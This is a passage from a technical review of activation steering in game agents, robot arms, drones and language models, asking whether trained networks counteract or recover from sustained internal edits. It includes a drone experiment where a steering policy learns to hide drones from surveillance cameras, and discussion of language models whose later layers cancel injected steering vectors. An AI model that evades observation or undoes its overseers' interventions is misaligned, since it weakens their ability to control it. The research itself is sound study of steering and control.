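Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, found a similar pattern in three language models. They built vectors from activations at the last token of a prompt that requested a behaviour, just before the model replied. These vectors produced the behaviour in 47.6% of responses on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over finished answers that showed it. Both figures use the best settings found in a search. Unlike the gridworld agent, a language model can have useful differences in its activations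 before the decision, because the request is part of its input.

Even a good steering vector can fail if it is applied too late. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes edits that made a model reason step by step instead of answering directly. When the researchers steered a single internal feature, the effect dropped sharply if they applied the edit after the first token, presumably because the model had already begun a direct answer.

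An edit's effect can also seem to disappear in later layers. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 18 layers of a vision-language-action model to predict how much of a task remained. They then shifted the first layer's activations along its probe's direction to represent the robot as a fifth of the task further on. The later layers' probes gave the same predictions as before, and the robot's actions did not match those from later in the task.

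The experiment does not show whether this was self-correction. Each layer in this network adds its output to what it receives, so the edit should carry forward unless a later layer cancels it. A later layer may have cancelled the edit, which would count as a correction. Or the edit may have persisted along a direction that neither the later probes nor the robot's decisions depended on, which would not.

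The evidence for recovery is stronger in the language model that McKenzie and colleagues steered off topic, because it visibly went off topic before it returned. When they switched off 26 internal features they had linked to staying on topic, the model made repeated attempts at an answer 25% less often. The return therefore depended partly on those features, which would not be true if the edit had failed to affect the model.

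### How policy gradient steering works

Policy gradient steering builds its vector from the actions the agent took, weighted by how well they turned out:

v = E[ρₜ · (Gₜ − b(oₜ)) · ∇ₕ log π(aₜ | oₜ)]

Here π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy gave the action it took at step t. The gradient ∇ₕ log π(aₜ | oₜ) is the direction in which changing the activations h would raise that probability fastest. Gₜ is the reward from step t onwards under a new objective that the researchers choose. In the gridworld, they gave successful runs +1 for taking the upper route and −1 for taking the lower one.

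Subtracting the baseline b(oₜ), a typical reward, makes the estimate less noisy. The factor ρₜ adjusts for runs that came from a different policy, and equals 1 if the agent produced the runs itself. E averages over all recorded steps.

With one run along each route and a baseline of zero, the two steps at the fork contribute, up to a constant,

∇ₕ log π(up) − ∇ₕ log π(down) = ∇ₕ log[π(up)/π(down)]

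This direction most quickly raises the odds of moving up rather than down. It is nonzero because the two runs took different actions, even though their activations were identical. The other steps on the route tend to add little, because the gradient is small when an action was already almost certain.

The researchers added the vector v, scaled by α, to the activations at every step. The probability of taking the upper route rose to 0.82 whether they built the vector from 20 of the agent's own runs or from a single demonstration of each route. More data did not reliably help. In a separate comparison, the probability was 0.86 with 16 runs and 0.72 with 32.

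### Setting the strength

The strength α can come from a limit on how much the edit changes the action probabilities. Poupart and colleagues measure this change with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the edited policy π̃ gives every action the same probability as the original:

KL = Σₐ π(a) log[π(a)/π̃(a)]

For a small edit, the average KL divergence is approximately ½α²·vᵀFv. F is the *Fisher matrix*, which records how sensitive the action probabilities are to changes in the activations, and vᵀFv is their sensitivity to a push along v. Setting the approximation equal to a chosen limit ε gives

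α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

If vᵀFv is 0.8 and the limit is 0.1, then α is 0.5. A vector to which the policy is more sensitive gets a smaller α. With a limit of 0.1, the edited agent took the upper route with probability 0.80. (For the 0.82 result, the researchers instead chose α by trying several values on separate validation runs.)

The limit applies to an average over observations, so it allows a large change at one important square. At the start, the edit raised the probability of moving up from 0.42 to 0.73 and lowered the probability of moving down from 0.54 to 0.19. This is a KL divergence of about 0.31, roughly three times the average limit.

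An agent that walks into the wall stays where it is and chooses again, so these probabilities give it a chance of about 0.73/(0.73 + 0.19), or 0.79, of taking the upper route. This is close to the measured 0.82. The short-horizon effect predicts the long-horizon effect well here because the agent makes only one choice that affects its route.

The researchers did not remove the edit after the first move, but they report that on the first square of the upper route, the unedited policy moves right with probability 0.91 and turns back with probability 0.01. Without the edit, the agent would therefore almost always continue to the goal by the upper route rather than return to the lower one.

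Keeping the edit on makes the agent slightly less efficient. On the last square before the goal, the agent should move down, but the vector raises the probability of moving up, which is useless there, from 0.05 to 0.19. The average upper-route run took about 4.5 moves with the edit, compared with 4.4 for the unedited agent.

Poupart and colleagues also tested their method on chess puzzles, where it multiplied the probability of the correct move by about 1.5 on average. They scored one move per puzzle and played no full games, so they measured only a short-horizon effect.

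### Passing over a full match

The football experiment tests the method over a much longer run. The teams come from *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). A match lasts 3,000 steps, and each team's ten outfield players use copies of one memoryless network. A team called *group_pressure*, which had trained with extra rewards for defending, rarely passes. In five matches against itself, it completed an average of 6.0 passes per match, compared with 116 for the team that passed most.

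Poupart and colleagues built a vector using a reward for completed passes and applied it throughout new matches. They compared it with other methods at about the same KL limit of 0.1. One was *LoRA*, which trains a small set of changes to the weights. The table gives averages per match and standard deviations between matches.

| Method | Passes attempted | Passes completed | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
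| No edit | 12.8 ± 7.7 | 6.0 ± 4.6 | 0.20 ± 0.45 |
| Random vector | 17.8 ± 11.5 | 5.6 ± 6.6 | −0.20 ± 0.84 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.0 ± 11.9 | 4.8 ± 6.5 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| LoRA | 56.4 ± 23.8 | 32.0 ± 17.7 | −0.40 ± 0.55 |
| Policy gradient steering | 64.0 ± 31.0 | 29.8 ± 16.0 | −0.40 ± 1.14 |

The edited team attempted five times as many passes and completed just under half of them, about the same share as before. The size of the increase is very uncertain because there were only five matches. A rough 95% interval for the rise in completed passes is 4 to 43.

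The average goal difference fell by 0.6, but five matches are too few to show whether the edit made the team worse. It might have, because more passing does not always improve play. When Song and colleagues rewarded passes during training, their teams passed more, but most of the passes were unnecessary and could easily lose the ball.

Fine-tuning's poor result does not show that editing activations works better than changing weights. LoRA also changes weights and did as well as policy gradient steering. In the gridworld, fine-tuning had the strongest effect.

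A sustained edit can change a total, such as the number of attempted passes, more easily than it can steer an agent along a long route. One wrong turn can undo all the correct turns before it, whereas each extra pass adds to the total whether or not the next one succeeds. The ten players make about 30,000 choices in a match, so 64 attempted passes are about one choice in 470, up from one in 2,300. The edit made passing more common but fell far short of controlling the whole match.

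The result also depended on how the researchers built the vector. One comparison varied the *discount factor*, which sets how much credit an action gets for later rewards. Without an edit, the team completed 7.4 passes. A factor of 0.25, which gives an action only 1.6% of the credit for a reward three steps later, raised this to 29.8. A factor of 1, which gives full credit for every later pass in the match, left it almost unchanged at 7.2. A factor of 0, which gives no credit for later rewards, also had little effect, with 8.8 completed passes.

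Vectors for other teams sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. With one vector meant to increase its passing, a team called *flank_pass* completed 28.2 passes, down from 70.2. However, vectors built from *group_pressure*'s matches against one opponent increased its passing against all four opponents tested.

The match totals show that the team did not return to its usual passing quickly enough to cancel the effect of the edit, but not whether the effect stayed constant. A burst of passing in the first half could produce the same total as a steady increase. Passing counts for each part of the match would distinguish these two cases.

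Poupart and colleagues did not remove the edit midway through a match. Since the network has no memory, any effect that lasted after the edit stopped would have to come from changes the edit had caused in the score and the positions of the ball and players. If passing soon fell back to its old rate, this would show that those changes had faded or did not affect passing, not that the network had resisted the edit.

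## Robot arms under constant and feedback-adjusted edits

A robot arm moving a mug has less freedom than a football team, because it can lift the mug higher or carry it faster but must still come down to the table, grasp the mug and put it in the right place. Several research groups have edited vision-language-action models to change how an arm moves during such tasks.

### Neurons chosen by the words they promote

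Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that many neurons in these models still represent ordinary words and ideas after training on robot actions. They used this finding to choose which neurons to edit.

Each layer contains a feed-forward block, whose output is a weighted sum with one term per neuron:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

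Here mᵢ is the neuron's activation, which depends on the current input, and vᵢ is its *value vector*, a list of numbers that stays fixed after training. The researchers treated each value vector as if it were the model's final output and checked which words it would make most likely. They grouped neurons that promote similar words, such as words about speed. The edit overwrites the activations of one group with the same constant at every step.

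In simulation, OpenVLA's hand moved 27.7% further on average with a "fast" group switched on than with a "slow" group. That figure compares two edits, so it doesn't show how much either one changed the robot's unedited behaviour.

The researchers also edited a model called π₀-FAST on a real arm, after training it on demonstrations that varied in height and speed. The "low" edit produced the lowest movements and the "slow" edit the slowest, but the "high" and "fast" edits produced movements much like those with no edit. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movements as high and fast. If so, the arm moved normally because these edits had nothing to change, not because it recovered from them.

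In the tests on the real arm, the height results come from complete edited runs. For speed, the researchers computed the action that each edit would have produced at every step, but the robot carried out only the unedited action. The speed result therefore shows only short-horizon effects along the robot's usual route. A robot that had moved more slowly would have seen different images and might have sped up again.

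### Adjusting the strength as the arm moves

In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) compared constant edits with their method, CTRL-STEER, which adjusts the strength of the edit in response to what the arm is doing. They used versions of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, and ran 40 tasks 20 times each. Every edit overwrote ten neurons, and the constant edits set them to 5, 10 or 20.

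One of their two feedback methods is *proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control*, a standard technique in engineering. At each step it computes the error e, which is the target height or speed minus the current one, and sets the strength of the edit to

strength(t) = 4·e(t) + 0.5·[e(0) + e(1) + … + e(t)] + 1·[e(t) − e(t−1)]

The researchers kept the result between 0 and 20.

The first term is proportional to the current error, and on its own it can leave the arm short of the target. Suppose the target is 10 cm above the arm's usual height, each unit of strength holds the arm 1 cm higher, and the controller applies one unit of strength per centimetre of error. The arm settles 5 cm above its usual height, where the remaining 5 cm of error produces a strength of 5, enough to hold it there. If the arm rose further, the error would shrink, the edit would weaken and the arm would sink back.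 Engineers call the remaining error a *steady error*.

The second term, the integral, removes the gap by adding up past errors. While the arm is below the target, this sum grows and strengthens the edit, until the strength reaches 10 and the arm reaches the target. The third term responds to how quickly the error is changing. It weakens the edit when the arm approaches the target fast, which helps prevent overshooting.

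Babu and colleagues include the integral term because the model learned its movements for another purpose, so its training may conflict with the edit and leave a steady error. In effect, they claim that the trained policy counteracts a sustained edit, much as a contracting policy limits the effect of a constant push in the deviation formula.

The other controller is a small network trained by reinforcement learning, separately for each task. It sets a different strength for each of the ten neurons. Its reward combined task success with height or speed, and its training started from the PID controller's output.

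### How much height and speed changed

The table averages the published LIBERO results over the four groups of tasks.

| Edit | Height (m) | Success in height test | Speed (cm/s) | Success in speed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 71.4% | 14.2 | 71.4% |
| Constant, 5 | 0.791 | 70.8% | 14.4 | 71.6% |
| Constant, 10 | 0.790 | 71.3% | 14.1 | 57.9% |
| Constant, 20 | 0.756 | 27.4% | 12.3 | 1.9% |
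| PID | 0.791 | 71.0% | 14.3 | 72.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.787 | 73.9% | 14.2 | 76.1% |

Weak constant edits barely changed how the arm moved. In the LIBERO-Goal group, for example, an edit of strength 5 raised the arm's average height from 1.056 to 1.060 m. The strongest edit ruined most runs and left the arm lower and slower on average than it was without an edit.

The feedback controllers changed height and speed no more than the weak constant edits did. Neither shifted the average height in any of the 40 tasks by more than about 2 cm, and some of those shifts were downwards. Success on LIBERO stayed high, but there was almost no steering, so this result is weak evidence for Babu and colleagues' conclusion that feedback gives a better trade-off between steering and success. A constant edit of 10 did equally well in the height test.

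The reinforcement-learning controller raised success to 76.1% in the speed test without making the arm faster. Success was part of its reward, so it may have found edits that help the arm finish the task. A version that did not start from the PID controller's output left success at 71.0%, about the same as without edits.

The researchers also report the *area above threshold*, which adds up how far the arm is above a set height at every step. This measure can mislead because longer runs have more steps to add up. In another model, X-VLA, the reinforcement-learning controller raised the area from 162 to 400, although the average and 95th-percentile heights fell slightly.

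The results are more encouraging on BridgeData V2, where the researchers tested pick-and-place tasks in a different simulator. Average speed rose from 16.9 cm/s to 18.9 with PID control (12%) and 21.4 with reinforcement learning (26%). The success rate rose from 40% to 45.8% and 48.9%, respectively. In the height test, the area above threshold grew by about a fifth. Longer failed runs are unlikely to explain that growth, because more runs succeeded.

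A constant edit of 20 produced the highest speed on BridgeData, 25.2 cm/s, but cut success to 14.9%. Babu and colleagues do not report results for weaker constant edits on BridgeData, so a constant of 5 or 10 might have done as well as the feedback-adjusted edit. They also do not report the number of runs or any measure of spread for these figures.

### Did the policy counteract the edit?

The flat averages on LIBERO could mean that the policy cancelled the edit at every step, but there are several other possible explanations, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

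The PID controller's edits may have been too weak. Their strength is unclear because the controller's published settings don't fit its results. The target speed was 30 cm/s and the arm averaged about 14 cm/s, an error of 16. The settings multiply this error by 4, which gives a strength of 64, far above the limit of 20. The controller should therefore have spent most of its time at the limit, acting like the constant edit of 20. But fewer than 2% of runs succeeded under that constant edit, compared with 72.5% under the controller. The controller's actual edits must have been much weaker than its settings imply, perhaps because the software measured speed in other units.

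A record of the edit's strength over time would help show whether the policy counteracts the edit. If it does, the integral term should keep strengthening the edit while the arm stays where it was. If the strength stayed low, the policy may not have been counteracting the edit. Babu and colleagues published no such record and did not test a controller without the integral term. Steady error is a sensible reason to include that term, but they did not measure it.

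The choice of neurons may also have blunted the edit. The researchers looked for neurons that promote "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" or "backward", and the PID controller sends the same number to all ten that it edits. Raising "up" and "down" together could leave the arm roughly where it was. (The same constant did far more damage in the speed test than in the height test, so the two tests probably used different neurons, but the paper lists only one set of words.)

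The task itself could also limit how much an edit changes the arm's average height, because the arm has to reach the table to grasp an object. If a run of 200 steps includes 40 steps of carrying, and an edit raises the arm by 5 cm during those steps alone, the average height rises by only 1 cm. The 95th-percentile height should be less affected, since it reflects the highest part of the run. But on LIBERO-Goal it was 1.194 m both without an edit and with PID control, so the low phases of the task are unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless the arm is at its highest before it picks anything up.

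The averages also appear to leave out failed runs, because they match the figures for individual tasks when each task is weighted by its number of successes. This can change an average even if the arm moves the same way on each task. On LIBERO-Long, the average height fell from 0.832 to 0.804 m with the reinforcement-learning controller, but only from 0.833 to 0.829 m if all ten tasks count equally. The tasks take place at very different heights, and most of the drop came from a change in which tasks the arm completed. The low averages at strength 20 are unreliable for the same reason, and the speed figure there comes from only 15 successful runs out of 800.

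Leaving out failed runs can also hide an effect. Babu and colleagues describe a run in which a constant edit made the arm lift a mug so high that it hit the top of a microwave. That run failed, so its height would be left out of the average. An edit could raise the arm and cause failure in many runs without changing the average height in the successful ones.

Researchers could distinguish weak edits from active correction by comparing the edited and unedited actions on the same image, as Häon and colleagues did for speed, and also measuring where the arm ends up when the robot carries out the edited actions. If the edited action points higher at each step but the arm does not end up higher, something later in the loop is cancelling the edit. Nobody has published both measurements for the same edit.

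### Lifting an object higher or lower

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of the low phases by measuring height only while the arm carried an object. It used the π₀.₅ model on LIBERO-Spatial tasks and required the arm to lift the object either by no more than 10 cm or by at least 20 cm.

Like the more precise of the Sokoban edits, this edit makes the smallest change that brings a probe's reading into the desired range. Its feedback differs from PID control because it corrects the network's internal reading without checking where the arm went, so it guarantees the reading but not the movement.

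With the feedback-adjusted edit, the arm obeyed both limits far more often and kept a high success rate. Constant edits like those of Häon and colleagues met the 10 cm limit in about 74% of runs but never met the 20 cm one. As with their real arm, it was easier to make the robot move lower than higher. Picking the best of up to 100 possible movements at each replanning step satisfied the limits in under 10% of runs, so the unedited policy must rarely have met either.

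This makes it less plausible that LIBERO tasks don't allow a higher lift, or that a trained policy always cancels an edit meant to produce one. It also suggests that how an edit is built can matter as much as any correction the policy makes. This is only indirect evidence about CTRL-STEER, because π₀.₅ is a different model and the edits work differently.

The researchers also tried to control choices that the arm makes once per run. The table gives the share of runs in which the arm made the preferred choice. The wine bottle test used 100 simulated runs, and the other tests used 50 runs per method on a real arm.

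| Preferred choice | No edit | Constant edit | Probe-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base | 28% | 3% | 73% |
| Mug by its handle | 14% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana instead of fork | 52% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl instead of plastic | 48% | 94% | 100% |

The choice of object was easiest to control, perhaps because a single decision settles it. Buurmeijer and colleagues note that a later edit cannot undo a choice the robot has already carried out. They scored whole runs and do not report how the effect changed over time, so it is unclear whether any edited arm started towards one object and then turned to the other. In both tests of object choice, a run counted as a success if the robot handled the chosen object, even if it did not finish using the blender or the oven.

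### Edits that help with the trained task

If training makes a policy counteract edits that conflict with its task, the policy should counteract helpful edits less. Two methods for robot arms are designed to make such helpful edits by keeping activations close to those seen in good runs.

Both use a filter that weakens some directions in the activations more than others. The researchers record activations during good runs and measure their variance v along each direction. The filter then multiplies the activation along that direction by

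v / (v + c)

where c is a constant that sets how strict the filter is. With c = 1, a direction with a variance of 9 keeps 90% of its value, and one with a variance of 0.1 keeps about 9%. Directions in which good runs vary a lot pass through nearly unchanged, and movement in other directions shrinks.

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* combines a filter built from successful runs with one built from failed runs to keep the directions that matter in successes but not in failures. On ten long LIBERO tasks, it raised the success rate of π₀.₅ from 43% to 80%. On three tasks with a real arm, the success rate rose by about 40 percentage points on average, although each task had only 15 trials.

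The LIBERO policies were unusually easy to improve because they came from early in fine-tuning. The researchers needed examples of failure, which fully trained policies rarely produce on LIBERO. But the method also helped a fully trained policy, GR00T N1.5, raising its success rate in simulated kitchens from 59% to 75%.

These gains are much larger than anything CTRL-STEER achieved, but the edit's aim of helping the policy with its task can't be the only reason. Contrastive activation addition, which adds a fixed vector, had the same aim and used the same kinds of runs, but it raised success on the ten LIBERO tasks by only 4 points. The filter's ability to act on several directions at once probably mattered too.

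COAST also reports the closest thing in these robot studies to a return during a sustained edit. It tracked the activations over time along the direction that best separated successes from failures. When the edited robot succeeded, its activations stayed close to those of earlier successes. When it failed, they either remained partly shifted or returned fully to the pattern of unedited failures, even though the filter was still applied at every step.

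New observations may have caused the activations to go back. A robot that misses its grasp sees an empty hand, as it did in earlier failures, and the network computes its activations from that image. The activations may instead have gone back first and caused the grasp to fail. The averages do not show which happened first. In either case, the robot returned to an earlier way of failing rather than recovering its goal.

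Lee's method uses only expert demonstrations and applies the filter in curved coordinates, so the directions it weakens depend on the current activations. In the deviation formula, it is meant to reduce r rather than supply a push u. Lee tested it by adding random noise to the robot's sensor readings. On the Square task, the noise cut the unedited policy's success rate from 79.0% to 39.7%. Across four tasks, the edit recovered 3.7 to 12.0 percentage points.

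A simpler method that averages recent actions did better on Square, with a 57.7% success rate and no edits to the activations. Combining the two methods gave 61.7%. Lee measured success, not the size of the deviation, so the improvement is consistent with the filter shrinking errors but does not prove that it does.

### Prompting a lost robot to reason

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) used an edit to correct a mobile robot after it had gone wrong. The robot follows written directions using a model called AwareVLN, which sometimes writes out its reasoning before it chooses a movement. In simulation, the model wrote out its reasoning in 12% of decisions with its usual camera but in only 3% with the fisheye camera used on the real robot.

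The researchers built a steering vector from the difference between activations that led to reasoning and those that led straight to an action, and added it only at the first output token. At a strength of 4, the vector made the model reason every time, while random vectors had no such effect. The model then reads its own reasoning, so a change at a single token could shape the whole decision.

In the real-world trials, the robot started each task unedited. If an operator judged that it had committed to a wrong choice or become stuck in a loop, the researchers switched the edit on. Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4% over just over 40 trials. These percentages fit 43 trials, in which the robot succeeded in 16 without the edit and in 16 of the other 27 with it.

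The edit could not have lowered the success rate, because it was used only after a failure. The experiment also didn't test giving the robot a second chance without the edit, or with a random vector instead. A robot caught in a loop might well have stayed there, but one that had taken a wrong turn could have recovered without help. The 16 rescues may therefore include some that would have happened anyway.

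In the same study, Makowski and colleagues changed the robot's inputs instead of its activations, and found that the effect on a model's next actions did not predict the effect on a whole route. They blurred the images that navigation models keep from earlier in a route. This changed CorrectNav's next actions considerably and AwareVLN's less. But when the models had to complete whole routes with 90% of the stored images blurred, CorrectNav's success rate fell from 56.0% to 35.8%, and AwareVLN's fell from 58.2% to 15.7%. The researchers attribute the difference to how well each model uses its other inputs to cope with altered decisions.

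### A second network that learns when to edit

Das and colleagues achieved stronger control over complete runs than CTRL-STEER, and their edits did not have to help with the original task. Their policy flies eight small drones to assigned goals without collisions. To get quantities to edit, they use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites the activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. At every step, a second policy chooses a gain m and an offset c for each selected feature and replaces its value ℓ with mℓ + c.

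The second policy was trained by reinforcement learning over complete flights. When each drone had to follow a given speed and direction as well as reach its goal, the average error in each component of its velocity fell from 0.322 to 0.085 m/s. Collisions stayed rare, and the share of drones that reached their goals safely went from 88.8% to 89.9%.

A constant edit reduced the error only to 0.305 m/s. Comparing it with the learned edit overstates the benefit of feedback, because the learned edit changed several features and the constant edit changed only one direction. A probe-based edit modelled on Buurmeijer and colleagues' method adapted to each situation but still left an error of 0.294 m/s, so adapting to the current state was not enough. The learned edits had an advantage because their training rewards depended on what happened later in the flight, including how the drones responded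 to earlier edits.

Both the gains and the offsets were needed. Offsets alone reduced the error to 0.129 m/s, but they also lowered the share of collision-free flights from 99.0% to 80.6%. Gains alone hardly changed the error.

The second policy could also produce behaviour that the drones had never learned. When the researchers added surveillance cameras to the room, the policy cut the number of times a camera could see a drone by about two-thirds, while the share of drones reaching their goals safely fell only from 92.4% to 91.2%. Where cameras covered most of the room, some drones avoided them by stopping short of their goals.

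Das and colleagues suggest that small edits at each step can compound into a large change over a flight. It is also possible that the second policy kept correcting the drones whenever they began to fly in their usual way. The results show that the two policies together can follow a new instruction, but not how strongly the original policy counteracted the edits. The targets also differed from those in CTRL-STEER. A planner had made sure that the drones could fly the requested speeds around the obstacles, whereas the target in CTRL-STEER was twice the arm's starting height, during tasks that required the arm to come down.

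The researchers did not switch off the second policy mid-flight. If they had, the drones would presumably have returned to their usual flight behaviour, because the original policy acts only on current readings, and a drone that had stopped short to avoid a camera would have headed for its goal.

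## Telling robust training, redundancy and feedback apart

Most observed returns to original behaviour fit more than one explanation. For example, the edited Sokoban agent took a shorter path after the edit stopped. It may have learned in training to plan well from any position, the squares that the edit missed may have kept its old plan, or the new image of the board may have been enough to start a new one. Five experiments would help tell these explanations apart, and the table shows the results expected under each.

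| Experiment | Robust training | Redundancy | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a fresh, unedited agent where the edited one ended up | Returns about as often | Returns less often, because it lacks the surviving copy of the old plan | Returns about as often |
| Hold the observations fixed after the edit | No distinct prediction | Hidden state returns anyway | Return weakens or fails |
| Edit every known copy of the goal at once | Later return unchanged | Edit works better from the first step, and returns become rarer | Later return unchanged |
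| Clear the edit's traces from memory when it ends | No distinct prediction | Little change, because the surviving copies already prevail | Return speeds up, because the observations have less to overwrite |
| Compare agents trained with and without disturbances | Agents trained with disturbances return more often | Little difference | Little difference |

Robust training and feedback predict the same result in two of the experiments. Comparing agents with different training is the clearest way to tell these two explanations apart.

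### Starting from the same position

In a simulator, researchers can save the state an edited agent has reached and let an unedited agent continue from there. If the edit has stopped and the agent has no memory, the edited and unedited agents will behave identically apart from chance, so comparing them would reveal nothing.

Comparing the edited agent with an unedited one is more useful while the edit is still being applied. Suppose an unedited agent leaves a side corridor 90% of the time. If the edited agent leaves it 85% of the time, the edit has almost no influence there, and the agent's return needs no special explanation. If the edited agent leaves only 20% of the time, the edit still has a strong effect, and the few returns happened despite it.

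A recurrent agent that starts afresh has an empty memory, which can hurt its performance. In the mazes that Li and colleagues used, the agent saw only nearby squares, so a fresh agent might wander because it didn't know the maze. Sokoban suits this experiment better because the image shows the whole board, so a fresh agent lacks only a plan. It may still need time to form one. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six extra steps of computation before the first move raised their agent's success rate by 4.7%, so a fair test would give the fresh agent a similar pause.

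The experiments that started walking robots and robot arms from unusual states did not use positions that an activation edit had produced.

### Holding the observations fixed

Researchers can hold the observations fixed by replaying those from an unedited run to the edited network. If the hidden state still returns to its original course, the network recovered without observing the consequences of its mistakes.

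But the recording still shows the real cheese or boxes. To remove that feedback too, researchers would have to alter the images, for example by drawing the cheese where the edit puts it.

Li and colleagues came closest to this experiment when they replayed observations to networks that started from random hidden states and checked whether the resulting loops produced the right actions. Researchers could test an edit the same way. They would start from an agent's normal loop, apply an edit of known size, replay the recording and check whether the network settles back into a loop with the right actions. If it settles into a loop with the wrong actions, any return to its original behaviour in the live environment must depend on changed observations.

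### Direct and mediated effects

Replaying observations also splits an edit's effect into two parts. Let Y be a measure of behaviour at some later step, such as the probability that the agent heads for its usual goal. The *direct effect* is the change in Y when the edited network receives the observations from the unedited run. The *mediated effect* is the further change when it receives the observations that its own actions produce.

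direct = Y(edit, original observations) − Y(no edit, original observations)

mediated = Y(edit, own observations) − Y(edit, original observations)

The direct and mediated effects add up to the total effect. Suppose Y is 0.9 without an edit, 0.3 with the edit and the original observations, and 0.8 with the edit and the agent's own observations. The direct effect is then −0.6 and the mediated effect is +0.5, so the total effect is only −0.1. The edit substantially changes the network's choices, but later observations cancel most of the change.

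If Y were also 0.8 with the original observations, the direct effect would be −0.1 and the mediated effect zero, so the edit would simply be weak. A researcher who recorded only the agent's final behaviour could not tell these two cases apart. The same problem arises with Babu and colleagues' edits, which barely changed the height and speed of the robot arms.

If a policy has no memory, editing its activations for one step can affect its later behaviour only by changing its action at that step, which changes the environment it then responds to. A recurrent policy can also carry the effect of the edit forward directly in its memory.

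A further run feeds the edited run's observations to the network with the edit off, to test whether those observations are enough to trigger a correction. The result may differ from that of a run with the edit on, because the edit may change how the network responds to the observations.

### Editing every copy of the goal

If redundancy protects a goal, editing several copies together should have more effect than the combined effects of editing each one separately. In the closest test in an agent, Mini and colleagues edited all eleven cheese-tracking channels. They kept the edit on throughout, so the test does not show whether the agent would have returned to its original behaviour less often after the edit ended.

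Neither Sokoban study edited the whole plan. Bush and colleagues edited one layer at a time, although they found that all three layers of their network represent the plan about equally well. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square. Editing every layer and every square on the route would be a stronger test.

Researchers can edit only the copies they know about, and some may be hard to find. Most of the evidence on this comes from language models and concerns a single *forward pass*, the computation that turns one input into one output.

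### Compensation within a single forward pass

*The Hydra Effect* makes the same split inside a network, with later layers in place of later observations. The direct effect of changing one layer is its effect when every other component keeps its original output. The total effect also includes how the later layers respond. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, removing a layer often did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone would have done. The expected damage was at least as great, since removing a layer may also disrupt others that rely on it.

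The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the score of the word the model originally favoured. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later layers made up about 70% of the drop in that score. Part of this recovery came from another attention layer that contributed more to the score. The rest came from late layers that normally lower the leading word's score and now lowered it less.

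Earlier researchers had suggested that networks learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but this model was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation on ordinary text for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The compensation was incomplete, varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes overshot the original effect. Part of it came from the network's final rescaling of its activations, which does not depend on backup components.

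Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied backup attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three heads contribute much of its preference for "Mary", the right name. Removing all three changed that preference, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Removing these backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

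They also prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component while the network is intact. Their method therefore removes the main heads, then measures how much more each remaining head matters. It ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups were specific to the heads removed.

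Mini and colleagues found the maze agent's eleven channels by looking at the unedited network, so they would have missed a dormant copy. Researchers could look for one by editing the eleven channels and then testing which other channels had become more important.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that such backups are dormant. In the same GPT-2 circuit, they found that seven of the ten heads their edit could reach responded linearly as the main signal weakened, and all seven were counterweights. It is hard to tell the two accounts apart by removing components. Suppose a head's contribution is 1 − λ, where λ is the strength of the main signal. In the intact network λ is 1, so the head contributes nothing and removing it has no effect. Once the main signal is gone, the head contributes 1, so it looks just like a dormant backup, and removing both does more damage than the separate removals would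 suggest.

An edit of intermediate strength can distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on only after a serious loss. At half strength, the counterweight already contributes 0.5, while the backup should still contribute nothing. On a task that asked language models to judge statements true or false, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the components' contributions at three strengths and used those lines to predict the contributions at two others. The median error was within 9% of each component's range, which favours gradual release over a switch, at least on that task.

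Later layers also correct earlier ones when nobody has removed anything. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that this happens several times on nearly every token. Later layers may also counteract a steering vector. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked an injected vector through a language model's later layers and found that its strength decayed exponentially, so those layers must have been adding something that opposed it.

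This kind of compensation finishes before the agent acts, so it can weaken an edit from the first step but can't by itself make the agent return to its original behaviour later. Agents that play games or control robots may compensate less than these language models, or not at all.

### Clearing the memory and varying the training

Setting a recurrent agent's hidden state to zero when an edit ends is the simplest way to clear its memory. But it makes the agent identical to a fresh one in the same position, so this repeats the experiment of starting a fresh agent there.

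A more precise method is to feed an unedited copy of the network everything the edited agent observed, then replace the agent's memory with the copy's. The new memory records the journey without any trace of the edit. If the agent returns sooner with this memory, those traces were delaying it. If nothing changes, the edit probably left little in memory. Researchers could also try the reverse, giving the edited agent's memory to an agent that never left its usual route. If that agent starts to follow the edited route, the memory alone can carry the edit's effect.

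Li and colleagues did something similar by transplanting a settled agent's memory, but at the start of an episode rather than after an edit. None of the Sokoban studies cleared or swapped the agent's memory when an edit ended.

Researchers comparing agents with different training need to give each one an edit with the same short-horizon effect. Training with disturbances may make a policy harder to push off course, and an agent that barely strayed would then look like one that returned quickly. The comparisons of legged robots trained with and without pushes tested recovery from shoves, not activation edits, so they don't settle whether such training makes a policy resist edits or recover from them faster.

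### A language model that resisted steering

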